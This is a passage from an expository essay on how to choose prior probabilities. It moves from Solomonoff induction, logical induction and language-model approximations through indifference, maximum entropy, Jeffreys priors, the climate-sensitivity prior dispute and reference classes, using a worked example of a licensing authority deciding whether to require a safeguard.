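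The approximations lose even this slow convergence, because of Putnam's argument. The construction that showed M to be uncomputable also applies to any computable prior. It sets the next bit to 0 if the prior gives 1 at least a 50% chance, and to 1 otherwise. The resulting infinite sequence is computable, but the prior gives it probability zero.

The simplest example is the uniform prior, which treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin. It always gives 1 a chance of exactly 50%, so the rule defeats it by always writing 0. After a hundred 0s, the prior still gives the next 0 a chance of 50%. A context tree with no memory, which uses (a + ½)/(n + 1), would soon give 0 a high probability on that sequence, but the rule defeats it with 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. One bit of memory is enough to learn that pattern, but some other sequence then defeats the improved version.

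Suppose one forecaster uses the uniform prior, and another gives a 50% chance to a fair coin and a 50% chance to a machine that prints 0 forever. After they watch ten 0s arrive, the first still gives a 50% chance that the next bit will be 0, while the second gives 99.95%. The first gives a chance of about 10^(−30) that the next hundred bits will all be 0, and the second gives about 99.9%. More 0s widen the gap. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved a general version of this in 2018. If one prior gives some chance to an event that another rules out, it must also give some chance that the two will move towards complete disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence.

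Nobody would seriously offer the uniform prior as an approximation to Solomonoff's, and Neth shows only that convergence isn't guaranteed. Two sensible approximations might agree on every pattern anyone is likely to meet, but this would have to be shown for each pair. They could disagree even with the same universal computer, because two ways of approximating the same prior can also rule out different sequences.

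Solomonoff's defenders could restrict themselves to approximations that agree about what has probability zero. Those would converge, but they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance. The appeal of Solomonoff's prior was that it assumed only that the world is computable, and defenders who make this reply lose that advantage.

A modest version of the reply seems useful in practice. If two officials have different computable priors, they can average them. The average is computable and gives some probability to everything that either official considered possible. If either prior describes the world correctly, the average will almost surely converge to it. Putnam's argument still applies to the average.

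Someone could also claim to hold the uncomputable prior and to use the computed figures only as reports of it, as 3.14 is a report of π. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma, but he doubts that a physical agent can have a prior that it can't compute. The comparison with π supports his doubt, because we know that 3.14 is off by less than 0.01 and can always compute a closer value, whereas someone who estimates M(x1)/M(x) doesn't know how far off she is. Everything she has said and done so far would fit countless other priors equally well, so it is hard to see what would make Solomonoff's the one she holds.

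Subjective Bayesians like Savage lose less if Neth is right, because they never expected evidence to lead all reasonable people to agree. Their position also suits the licensing authority better. Thirty deployments are far too few for a theorem about the limit to settle anything, so the officials would have to defend their priors even if Neth were wrong.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

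Some researchers start from the limits of real reasoners instead of approximating an unlimited one. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues look for a sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as claims about what a long computation will output.

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A slow process proves theorems one after another, and the prices change daily. Roughly, the prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. The ordinary sure-loss argument is much stricter, because any guaranteed loss counts against a reasoner, even one that only a logically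 omniscient bookmaker could find.

Suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 20 cents for one digit after another. A trader could sell one share for each digit, receiving 20 cents each time and paying out $1 about one time in ten. Her profit would average 10 cents a share, and her total profit would grow without limit. Her strategy needs almost no computation, so the criterion rules these prices out. If no efficient method can predict the digits, the price must approach 10 cents.

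Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. For any one trader, one can find prices at which it would not trade. The algorithm combines a list of traders into a single trader, adding more to the list each day, and sets prices at which the combined trader would not trade.

"Logical Induction" proves that the price of each claim settles down over time, and that the final prices obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at 1 and every contradiction at 0. Many patterns show up in the prices long before the proofs arrive. For example, if a program can't output both 0 and 1, the prices of these two outputs will eventually add up to no more than about $1, even while the program is too slow to run. The final prices also give every string at least a fixed fraction of its Solomonoff probability. Putnam's argument shows that no computable prior can do this, but it doesn't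 apply here because the final prices aren't computable, even though each day's prices are.

All of these results are about the long run. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether they meet the criterion. An engineer who used a logical inductor tomorrow to estimate the probability that a plant's control program will crash could therefore get 99% for no good reason, and the inductor would still meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing time, and it doesn't choose which claims are worth thinking about.

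### Bounded inductive rationality

Logical induction produces probabilities, but the authority needs to make a decision. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines rationality directly for an agent with limited computing power that makes a series of choices, each with a reward between 0 and 1.

They compare the agent with a set of hypotheses. Each one is a rule that can be computed quickly, and that picks an option and predicts the reward. The agent also predicts its own rewards, and it has to meet two conditions:

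- In the long run, its predictions are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent does, the agent must have tested it by repeatedly taking the options it picks, and the rewards in those tests must have fallen short of its predictions by a total that grows without limit.

For example, suppose one option pays the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should work out the digit, which nobody can do. Taking the 0.6 seems better. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if an agent meets their conditions and can't predict the digits better than chance, then over a long series of such choices, with varying digits and certain amounts, it will almost always take the certain amount when it is above 0.5 and the digit when it is below. They also prove that if the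 agent can quickly identify an option that guarantees some reward, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high.

One way to build such an agent is to run an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the balance of its account. The agent takes the option picked by the highest bidder, deducts the bid from that hypothesis's account and credits the reward to it. Hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of money, but a small regular allowance ensures they can always bid again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it judges, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with minor exceptions, the same amount isn't enough. Similarly, in Putnam's argument, the sequence that defeats a prior takes slightly more work to compute than the prior itself.

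The licensing authority could not safely follow this method. To test the hypothesis that going without the safeguard leads to only small losses, it would have to go without it repeatedly, and each accident would mean a loss of 100. The guarantee also doesn't cover any particular decision, because the first thousand choices don't affect an average over an endless series. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that no theory could identify the best way to use ten hours of computing on any given problem.

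### Language models as universal predictors

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are computable and predict many kinds of text. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to prove that training such a model approximates Solomonoff's prior and that the model's predictions approximate Solomonoff's. If this were right, anyone with an internet connection could consult something close to the ideal prior.

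Wan and Mei's argument relies on compression. A language model gives a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, can store a text to which the model gives probability P in about log₂(1/P) bits, and the model can recover the text from the code. Better predictions therefore give shorter codes. Wan and Mei add to each code a count of the decoding steps and a random seed for generating a continuation, and treat the result as a program that prints the text. They then define a prior, Q, by adding up 2^(−length) over these programs.

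Wan and Mei prove that Q(x) is never greater than M(x), because M adds up all the programs that print x and Q includes only some of them. This would hold even for a terrible language model. They also say that Q approaches M as training improves the model. Training does make Q larger by shortening the codes, but Wan and Mei give no bound on how far below M it remains.

Their formula suggests that Q gets further from M as the text gets longer. Each new token multiplies Q by about a quarter of the probability the model gives that token, so after 100 tokens Q is smaller than the model's probability for the text by a factor of about 4^100, or 10^60. M can't be smaller than the model's probability by more than a fixed factor, however long the text, because the model is itself a computable predictor.

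The factor of a quarter is the same for every token, so rescaling Q's predictions to add up to 1 cancels it and leaves the language model's own predictions. Wan and Mei's second theorem states this result, which isn't surprising, since they built Q from the model. The important step would be to show that Q's predictions are close to M's, but they assume this.

The proof also builds the trained model into the universal computer, so the model's size doesn't count towards the length of the programs. For a model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, this leaves out 128 billion bits. This is allowed because any universal computer will do, but it means that M already contains everything the model learned in training. Putnam's argument also applies to language models, as it does to any computable predictor. A program that runs the model and always prints the token that the model rates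 least likely will produce a text that the model never learns to predict.

Wan and Mei also tested a practical suggestion, which is to show a language model examples it finds hard. They gave small models ten worked examples of a classification task, choosing either ones the model had found hard or ones it had found easy. The hard examples led to higher accuracy in every case. The gain was large for one model with 3 billion parameters, whose accuracy at spotting spam rose from 77% to 90%, and tiny for one with 8 billion, which went from 85.2% to 85.6%. The result is useful, but it is weak evidence that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, since one might expect hard examples to be more informative either way.

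Young objects that the comparison leaves out training. Solomonoff's method predicts the continuation of a single sequence, but a language model learns from a large collection of separate documents. Joining the documents into one long sequence could add false patterns, such as alphabetical order. Young's alternative starts with a prior over universal computers and updates it on the collection, but it is uncomputable too. Young cites some experimental evidence for a looser resemblance. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network on the output of a universal computer and found that transformers, the kind used in most language models, predicted it best.

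None of this gives the officials a reason to trust a language model's figure for the chance of an accident. They would have to judge that figure as they would a human forecaster's, by how well the same model has done on similar questions.

### The cost of thinking

I. J. Good suggested a different standard for people who can't finish the calculation. Under what he called *type II rationality*, a person maximises expected utility after allowing for the time and effort that thinking takes, instead of ignoring them. It can then be rational to act on a rough probability even when a better one is available. Savage asked for a similar extension of probability theory in 1967.

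Suppose an engineer has read the plant's control program and puts the chance that it will crash at 3%. A crash would cost 100, and a patch certain to prevent it costs 2. If she stops thinking now, she should install the patch, for a loss of 2. If she ran the program first, she would have only a 3% chance of finding that she needed the patch, so her expected loss would fall to 0.06. Running the program is therefore worth 1.94, and she should do it if it costs less than that, including the cost of any delay.

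A perfectly coherent Bayesian would put this value at zero, because she would already know everything that follows from the code. For everyone else, thinking is valuable only if it might change the decision. If another afternoon with the code would move the engineer's probability to either 2.5% or 3.5%, she would install the patch in both cases, and the afternoon would be worth nothing. If it were equally likely to move her probability to 1% or 5%, she would skip the patch at 1%, and her expected loss would fall from 2 to 1.5, making the afternoon worth 0.5.

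Deciding whether to think more also takes thought, which leads to a regress. Stuart Russell and his colleagues avoid it by asking which program would perform best on a given machine, so that the designer decides in advance how much the machine should deliberate. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that such programs are generally hard to design. For the engineer, an upper limit on the value of further analysis is usually enough. A perfect answer would gain her 1.94, so no further analysis can be worth more than that. If the next step costs 3, she can install the patch without working out what the step might reveal.

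## Setting a starting probability by a formal rule

The officials could look for a rule that produces a reasonable prior directly from a description of their problem, instead of approximating Solomonoff's prior. Statisticians have proposed several, but in the licensing example some give a probability above the 2% break-even point and others give one below it.

The officials have so far considered only two accident rates, 0.1% and 5%. Under most formal rules, the prior spreads probability over every possible rate θ, from 0 to 1.

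### Equal probabilities

The *principle of indifference* gives equal probabilities to all the possibilities when nobody has a reason to favour one of them. Unequal probabilities would express a preference that the evidence doesn't support. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace applied this idea to unknown rates by treating every value of θ as equally likely beforehand, which is the *uniform prior*. Thirty clean deployments have probability (1 − θ)³⁰, so the chance of an accident in the next one is

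∫ θ(1 − θ)³⁰ dθ / ∫ (1 − θ)³⁰ dθ = [1/(31 × 32)] / [1/31] = 1/32

or 3.1%. In general, after *a* accidents in *n* deployments the estimate is (a + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's *rule of succession*. The expected loss without the safeguard is therefore 3.1, and the authority should require it.

Giving every possibility the same probability makes the answer depend on how someone lists the possibilities. If the list is "sound" and "flawed", each gets 50%. The first official had this prior and licensed the deployment without the safeguard. If an engineer splits "flawed" into four kinds of flaw, without learning anything new about the design, there are five possibilities with 20% each, so "flawed" gets 80%. The official's colleague had this second prior and required the safeguard.

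Quantities that vary continuously have the same problem. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and asked how likely the next cube is to have a side of 1 cm or less. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, gives two of the natural answers. Treating all lengths as equally likely gives 1/2. Treating all volumes up to 8 cm³ as equally likely gives 1/8, because a 1 cm cube has a volume of 1 cm³. Treating all face areas as equally likely gives a third answer, 1/4.

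The licensing authority could easily make this mistake. If it issues licences for batches of twenty deployments, it might treat every value of the chance of *at least one accident per batch* as equally likely. The prior for θ would then be proportional to (1 − θ)¹⁹, and after thirty clean deployments the estimated chance of an accident in the next one would be 1/51, or 1.96%. The authority would not require the safeguard, though it would have done so if it had treated every value of θ as equally likely instead.

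Defenders of indifference have to say which description is right. Schwarz says the tricky part is explaining what makes two possibilities similar enough to deserve equal probabilities. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* argues that the question is still open, since nobody has proved either that a consistent set of constraints could do this or that none could. This is a fair logical point, but an official can't use constraints that nobody has found.

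Equal probabilities can also mislead people who have good partial information. Rédei and Jing, in *Conditionally inaccessible decisions*, describe a machine that prints 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. On these outcomes, one lottery gains $1, −$1 or $2, and another gains $2, $3 or −$2. The first is better on average, at $1 against $0.83. A player who knows only that a 1 has probability 1/2, and splits the rest equally, values the first at $0.75 and the second at $1.25, so she picks the worse one. (Rédei and Jing state that she would also go wrong if she knew only the probability of a 2, but their arithmetic is mistaken there. She would value the lotteries at $1.08 and $0.50 and choose correctly.)

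### Maximum entropy

The physicist E. T. Jaynes extended the principle of indifference to people with partial knowledge. The *entropy* of a set of probabilities is −Σ p ln p, which is largest when the probabilities are all equal and zero when one outcome is certain. Jaynes's rule is to choose the probabilities with the greatest entropy among those that fit what is known. He argued that choosing any others would mean assuming information the person does not have.

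Jaynes's standard example of the maximum entropy rule is a die whose average over many throws is 4.5, instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die. Many sets of probabilities have that average. The rule picks the set with the highest entropy, in which the probabilities rise from 5.4% for a 1 to 34.7% for a 6. If nothing is known about the die, the rule gives each face 1/6, so the principle of indifference is a special case.

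Suppose the authority knows that the accident rates of comparable systems average 5%. Among priors for θ with that average, the one with maximum entropy is close to 20e^(−20θ). After thirty clean deployments it gives an estimate just under 2%, so the authority would leave the safeguard out. But the authority could also apply the maximum-entropy rule to whole sequences of deployments, requiring that 5% of deployments end in accidents on average. This makes the deployments independent, each with a 5% chance of an accident. As with the prior that treats every bit as a coin toss, the observations then don't change the estimate. It stays at 5% after thirty clean deployments, and the authority would require the safeguard.

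Maximum entropy is a good way to turn a constraint into a full set of probabilities once people have agreed on the possibilities. It doesn't determine what those possibilities are, and the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on how the quantity is described, so maximum entropy doesn't solve the cube factory problem.

### Jeffreys and reference priors

In 1946, the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys found a rule that gives the same answer however the quantity is described. The rule is based on how well data can distinguish one value from another. In 1,000 deployments, a rate of 0.1% would typically produce about one accident and a rate of 1% about ten, so the authority could usually tell them apart. It could rarely tell 50% from 50.9%, although the gap is the same size, because the number of accidents would vary by about 16 either way by chance. The *Jeffreys prior* gives equal probability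 to ranges whose ends data could distinguish equally well, so it puts more probability near 0 and 1 than in the middle.

The *Fisher information*, I(θ), measures how sharply data can distinguish θ from nearby values. For *n* deployments it is n/(θ(1 − θ)), and the Jeffreys prior is proportional to its square root:

prior(θ) ∝ √I(θ) ∝ 1/√(θ(1 − θ))

Replacing θ with another description of the same rate, such as the chance of an accident per batch, leaves every probability the same, because the square root of the information changes by exactly the factor needed. The estimate after *a* accidents in *n* deployments is (a + ½)/(n + 1), the same formula that context-tree weighting uses for bits. With no accidents in 30 deployments, the estimate is 0.5/31, or 1.6%. The expected loss without the safeguard is now 1.6, so the authority should leave the safeguard out.

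The uniform prior gave 3.1% for the same clean record of thirty deployments, so the decision depends on which rule is used. The two rules lead to opposite decisions for any clean record of 25 to 47 deployments.

However, invariance doesn't show that the Jeffreys prior is the right one. The prior also depends on how people plan to collect the data. If the plan had been to continue until the first accident, the Jeffreys prior would be proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)), which puts so much weight near zero that thirty clean deployments don't produce a usable posterior. But the thirty deployments went the same way under either plan, and it is hard to see why the plan should affect how dangerous the next one is. In the cube factory, applying the rule requires choosing a measuring instrument. A ruler with the same error at every length makes the prior uniform in length, and a scale with the same error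 at every weight makes it uniform in volume.

In 1979, José Bernardo proposed *reference priors*, chosen so that one would expect to learn the most about the unknown quantity from a long series of repeated experiments. For a single accident rate, this criterion also gives the Jeffreys prior. With several unknowns, Jeffreys's rule can give poor results. Bernardo's method does better, but the user first has to rank the unknowns by importance, and different rankings can give different priors.

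### Weakly informative priors

Many applied statisticians, including Andrew Gelman, prefer a *weakly informative* prior, which rules out absurd values and otherwise lets the data determine the estimate. The uniform prior, by contrast, gives a 50% chance that more than half of all deployments end in accidents, which no engineer would believe of a system proposed for licensing.

Adding some imaginary clean deployments to the uniform prior is a simple way to improve it. With eight, the expected accident rate before any real deployments is 10%, and the probability that θ is above one half falls to 0.2%. After the thirty real deployments, the estimate is 1/40, or 2.5%, and the authority should still require the safeguard.

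With *k* imaginary deployments the estimate is 1/(32 + *k*), which is 2% when *k* is 18 and corresponds to an average accident rate of 5% before the thirty deployments. The officials can ask whether what they already knew about such systems was worth more than 18 clean trials. Answering still takes judgment, but someone who has worked with similar systems can give reasons for their answer, which nobody can do for preferring single deployments to batches of twenty.

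### The value of more clean deployments

Real clean deployments have the same effect as imaginary ones, so under the uniform prior 19 more would lower the estimate to 1/51, just under 2%. Under the same prior, the chance that the next deployment is clean is 31/32. If that one is clean, the chance for the one after it is 32/33, and so on up to 49/50 for the last. The probability that all 19 are clean is the product of these chances, which is 31/50, or 62%.

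If another country is about to run 19 deployments without the safeguard, the authority could wait for the results, but this is worth very little for a single licence. There is a 62% chance that all 19 are clean. The authority could then skip the safeguard, which costs 2, and accept an expected loss of 1.96, so the expected gain from waiting is 0.62 × 0.04, or about 0.02. Waiting for 68 deployments would be worth more. There is a 31% chance that all of them are clean, and the estimate would then be 1%, so the expected gain is 0.31.

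It would be a bad idea for the authority to run the 19 trials itself without safeguards. Under the uniform prior, the trials would cause 0.59 accidents on average, an expected loss of 59, compared with a loss of 38 from fitting safeguards to all 19. The information gained would be worth about 0.02 per later deployment, or only 12 in total even if the authority then made one decision for 500 of them, which is less than the extra loss of 21. The authority would do better to fit the safeguard and record each time it activates, since each protected deployment then provides the same evidence without the risk.

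### Uniform priors on climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have had this argument about *climate sensitivity*, S, which is the eventual rise in average temperature if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. A 1979 report to the US National Academy of Sciences put S between 1.5 and 4.5°C. Many later researchers who calculated probabilities from observations found a more than 5% chance that S is above 6°C.

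Much of that chance came from the prior. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 extra watts per square metre, and S is 3.7/λ, where the *feedback parameter* λ is the extra heat the planet sends into space for each degree of warming. Observations often constrain λ more directly than S. When λ is small, a tiny change in it changes S a lot. As in the cube factory example, the probabilities depend on which quantity the prior is uniform in. A prior uniform in S from 0 to 20°C makes a value of S between 10 and 20°C ten times as likely as one between 2 and 3°C, while a prior uniform in λ makes the higher range less than a third as likely as the lower one.

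Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, showed that any probabilistic estimate of S depends critically on such choices. They proposed using a prior uniform in whatever quantity the user wants to forecast. When that quantity was warming during the twenty-first century, the range for S was 1.4 to 4.1°C. A prior uniform in S gave an upper bound of 11.6°C, which Frame and colleagues raised to 14.5°C in 2014 after correcting errors in the calculation.

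James Annan and Julia Hargreaves criticized the proposal in *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, a 2006 manuscript. They pointed out that a uniform prior from 0 to 20°C is far from representing ignorance, because it gives a 70% chance that S is above 6°C before anyone looks at the data. Stopping at 10°C reduces this to 40%. Some cut-off is needed, because the satellite data they used don't exclude a λ of zero, which corresponds to infinite S, and an unlimited uniform prior then yields no posterior. The upper tail therefore depends heavily on the chosen cut-off.

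They also showed that the proposal is incoherent. Suppose a measurement of a quantity X is 2, with a standard error of 0.5. A prior uniform in X gives a 2.3% chance that X is above 3. A prior uniform in X⁴ gives a 7.8% chance that X⁴ is above 81, although this is the same event. Someone who used both priors would pay 0.97 for a ticket that returns 1 if X is below 3, and 0.07 for one that returns 1 if X⁴ is above 81. She would spend 1.04 and get back 1 whatever happened.

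Annan and Hargreaves started instead from a survey of climate experts and updated on satellite measurements. The analysis of those measurements came out more than ten years after the survey, so the experts could not have taken it into account. The resulting 5–95% range for climate sensitivity was 1.2 to 3.6°C. They then tried a much more alarming prior, with a 15% chance of a sensitivity above 6°C and a 5% chance of one above 10°C, and the range widened only to 1.3 to 4.2°C. With invented data that pointed to a sensitivity of about 9°C, this second prior gave a range of 6.4 to 14.3°C, so it didn't exclude high values by assumption.

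This seems the best argument in the dispute, because it shows that the high tail disappears under priors that climate scientists could defend, including some pessimistic ones. Annan recounts in *uniform prior dead at last* (2009) that journals rejected several versions. *Climatic Change* then published one, which appeared in print in 2011.

In *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (2014), Nic Lewis, who had found the errors in the 2005 calculation, reanalysed its data with a Jeffreys prior, which is set by a formal rule. He got a median of 2.4°C. Uniform priors raised the median by almost half and nearly tripled the upper bound. In a second case he reports, the same satellite study has an upper bound of about 3.5°C on its original basis and 14.2°C as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) restated it in 2007 with a uniform prior.

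Lewis's prior would be a strange belief to hold about climate sensitivity, since at 5°C it is typically less than a hundredth of its peak. Lewis expects most climate scientists to call it ridiculous, but he replies that he chose it to let the data determine the result, not to describe anyone's beliefs, and that a method with no prior gives nearly the same range. His approach is a reasonable way to report one experiment. However, Annan argues in *comment on frame et al* (2006) that users want an estimate based on everything scientists know, not on one study as if nobody had known anything before it. That is clearly the estimate someone choosing a policy needs.

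Judith Curry rejected both approaches in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011). She argued that the models are not good enough to justify a single probability distribution, and suggested methods that allow a range.

Later assessments reduced the problem mainly by adding evidence. *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, including Annan and Hargreaves, 2020) combined the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming so far, and the climates of the distant past. Its main calculation used a prior uniform in λ and gave a 5–95% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. In repeat calculations with other priors and with changes to the evidence, the lower end fell no further than 2.0°C, but the upper end rose as high as 5.7°C, so the upper tail is still less certain.

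The IPCC's next report expressed only medium confidence in the upper bound. Marvel and Webb (2024), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth’s climate sensitivity*, recommend that future assessments openly ask experts for their priors. They also show that the choice of climate reconstruction matters as well as the prior. With the same prior and the same simple model, two published reconstructions of the last ice age give climate sensitivity ranges of 1.2 to 3.7°C and 2.6 to 4.7°C.

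### Priors as attitudes to epistemic risk

If no rule singles out one prior, perhaps several are reasonable. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends this view in his 2022 book *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*. He thinks choosing a prior is like choosing a gamble in which the prize is accuracy. A credence near 0 or 1 will be either very accurate or very inaccurate, depending on whether the claim is true, and people may reasonably differ in how much of that risk they accept.

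The two officials are an example. Suppose the penalty for inaccuracy is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, which is 1 if the design is flawed and 0 if it is sound. A credence of 50% has a penalty of 0.25 either way. A credence of 80% has a penalty of 0.04 if the design is flawed and 0.64 if it is sound. The official who weights the best and worst cases equally gives a credence of 80% a score of 0.34, so she prefers 50%. The official who weights the best case at 80% and the worst at 20% gives it a score of 0.16, the lowest he can reach, so he prefers 80%, and neither official is mistaken by their own standard.

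But a credence of 20% also scores 0.16 for him, because it is the same gamble in the other direction. Starting from 20%, he would put the chance of an accident at about 0.4% after the thirty deployments, and would leave the safeguard out. So his attitude to risk is compatible with two priors that lead to opposite decisions, and doesn't determine which he should use. Pettigrew can accept this, since he is arguing that rationality permits more than one prior, but the authority still needs a prior to act on. The colleague's actual reason for 80% was that other designs from the same maker had gone wrong. That is evidence about this design, and the people who live near the plant have more reason to care about it than about his attitude to risk.

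### Checking whether the prior matters

Statisticians recommend trying more than one prior, even when they disagree about where priors come from. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), by the physicist Robert Cousins, quotes this advice from both Bernardo, who favours formal rules, and Michael Goldstein, who favours personal judgment. In Goldstein's words, "Sensitivity Analysis is at the heart of scientific Bayesianism." *Topics in statistical data analysis for high-energy physics* (2010) recommends varying both the prior's width and its mathematical form. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) suggests comparing a uniform prior with one that is uniform in the logarithm when a quantity's plausible values span several powers of ten. The logarithmic prior makes a rate between 0.1% and 1% as likely as one between 1% and 10%.

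For the licensing example, four priors give these results:

| Prior for the accident rate | Predicted chance of an accident in the first deployment | Predicted chance of 30 clean deployments | Estimate after 30 clean deployments | Require the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 3% | 3.1% | Yes |
| Uniform plus 8 imaginary clean deployments | 10% | 23% | 2.5% | Yes |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 10% | 1.6% | No |
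| Uniform in the logarithm, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 | 9% | 65% | 0.4% | No |

The two columns of predictions help show which priors to take seriously. Both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior give an accident in the first deployment a probability of one half. Anyone who would have refused a first deployment at those odds doesn't really hold either prior. The officials should compare these predictions with what they would have expected before the first deployment. If they instead picked the prior that best predicted the thirty clean deployments and then updated it on them, they would count the same evidence twice.

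A published result should state the preferred estimate and where the answer changes. Here the authority could report that, for priors of the second kind in the table, it would require the safeguard only if it had expected an accident rate above 5% before the thirty deployments. Readers who disagree with the authority's prior can then work out what follows from their own. They can't do this when the prior is hidden. Some climate scientists have estimated S directly from observed quantities without stating a prior, and Annan and Hargreaves (2020) reinterpret several of these calculations to show which priors they implied.

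With enough data, the choice of prior barely affects the result. The log posterior is the log likelihood plus the log prior, plus a constant. Each independent observation adds a term to the log likelihood, while the log prior stays the same. After 90 accidents in 3,000 deployments, the uniform and Jeffreys priors both give an accident probability of 3.0%.

The number of accidents matters more here than the number of deployments. With no accidents, the uniform estimate stays about twice the Jeffreys one however long the record gets. After 300 clean deployments they are 0.33% and 0.17%. Both are far below the break-even probability of 2%, so they lead to the same decision. If an accident did ten times as much harm, the break-even probability would be 0.2% and the two estimates would fall on opposite sides of it. More data can't correct a prior that gives the true rate a probability of zero,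 and it helps only slowly when competing hypotheses predict almost the same observations, as climate sensitivities of 10°C and 20°C do.

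## Estimating from base rates and component steps

A formal rule estimates the probability of an accident from the thirty clean deployments alone, without using anything else the officials know. The officials can also look up how often similar hazardous systems have failed, or use engineers' knowledge of how accidents start to break an accident into steps and estimate the chance of each. People use both methods for events that have never happened, such as the arrival of a new technology, though with much less evidence.

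### Choosing a reference class

A *reference class* is a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. The estimate is the *base rate*, the frequency of that outcome in the class. Suppose the officials find three classes that fit the new deployment. Accidents occurred in 1% of deployments across the whole industry, 3% of deployments of the same maker's other designs, and 10% of deployments of systems that use the same coolant.

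The estimate still has to allow for the thirty deployments without an accident. One way is to treat a base rate of 1 in N as if it came from N imaginary deployments with one accident among them. Adding the thirty deployments lowers the estimate to 1 in (N + 30).

| Reference class | Base rate | Estimate after 30 clean deployments | Require the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems in the industry | 1% | 0.8% | No |
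| The maker's other designs | 3% | 1.6% | No |
| Systems with the same coolant | 10% | 2.5% | Yes |

All three base rates are correct, and the new deployment belongs to all three classes. The cases in a narrower class resemble the new one more closely, but there are fewer of them, so the narrowest class isn't always the best guide. The maker may have built only two other systems with this coolant. The officials also need a reason to think that a resemblance affects the risk of an accident. The coolant class deserves a lot of weight if most of its accidents began with a coolant leak, but little if they happened because the plants were fifty years old.

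The usual advice is to list several classes, take a rate from each, weight the rates by how closely each class resembles the new case, and then adjust for what is special about that case. One official gives 60% of the weight to the maker's other designs and 20% to each of the other two classes. Her average is 4%, which the clean record lowers to 1/55, or 1.8%. Her colleague is more worried about the coolant, so he gives that class 40%, the maker's designs 50% and the industry 10%. His average is 5.6%, which the record lowers to 2.1%. Their estimates are much closer than the 1.0% and 2.4% they started with, but they still disagree about the safeguard. Neither should let the thirty clean deployments influence the weights, since the last step already accounts for them.

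The choice of reference class affects estimates more in some subjects than in others. Narayanan and Kapoor give examples in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Past tosses of a coin are a very good guide to the next one. Two car insurers with different records might disagree by 20% about a driver's risk, which is good enough for selling insurance. Choosing a class is harder for political events. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever left, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that people could class a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

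Narayanan and Kapoor put human extinction caused by AI beyond the far end of Tetlock's range. People have suggested comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That seems right about extinction as a whole, although some of the events that could lead to it have closer precedents.

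A large body of data doesn't help much if the event lies far outside its range. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. The share of attacks that kill more than a given number of people falls in a regular pattern as that number rises. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously. The pattern holds in the data over a thousandfold range of death tolls, but the calculation assumes that it continues over a further ten-millionfold range. If the trend curved down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

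### A base rate for something that has never happened

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used reference classes to estimate when *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would arrive. He defined AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Once a year this person hears how much effort went into the research and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability they should give to AGI arriving by 2036.

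Laplace's rule of succession, with each year as a trial, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. Hardly anyone would give an ambitious research project such high odds. At the end of 2020, after 64 years without AGI, the rule still gives about 20% for the next 16 years. Davidson thinks this is too high because the rule's initial probability was too high.

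His remedy is to choose the starting chance, and he calls the result a *semi-informative prior*. The user picks a start date, a unit that counts as one trial, and a *first-trial probability*, f. After n failures, the chance of success at the next trial is

1/(1/f + n)

This is the method the officials used, with 1/f in place of N. Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2. Davidson's central choice was a start date of 1956, one calendar year per trial and an f of 1/300. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance that all of the next 16 years fail is

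363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That leaves 16/379, or 4.2%, for success by the end of 2036.

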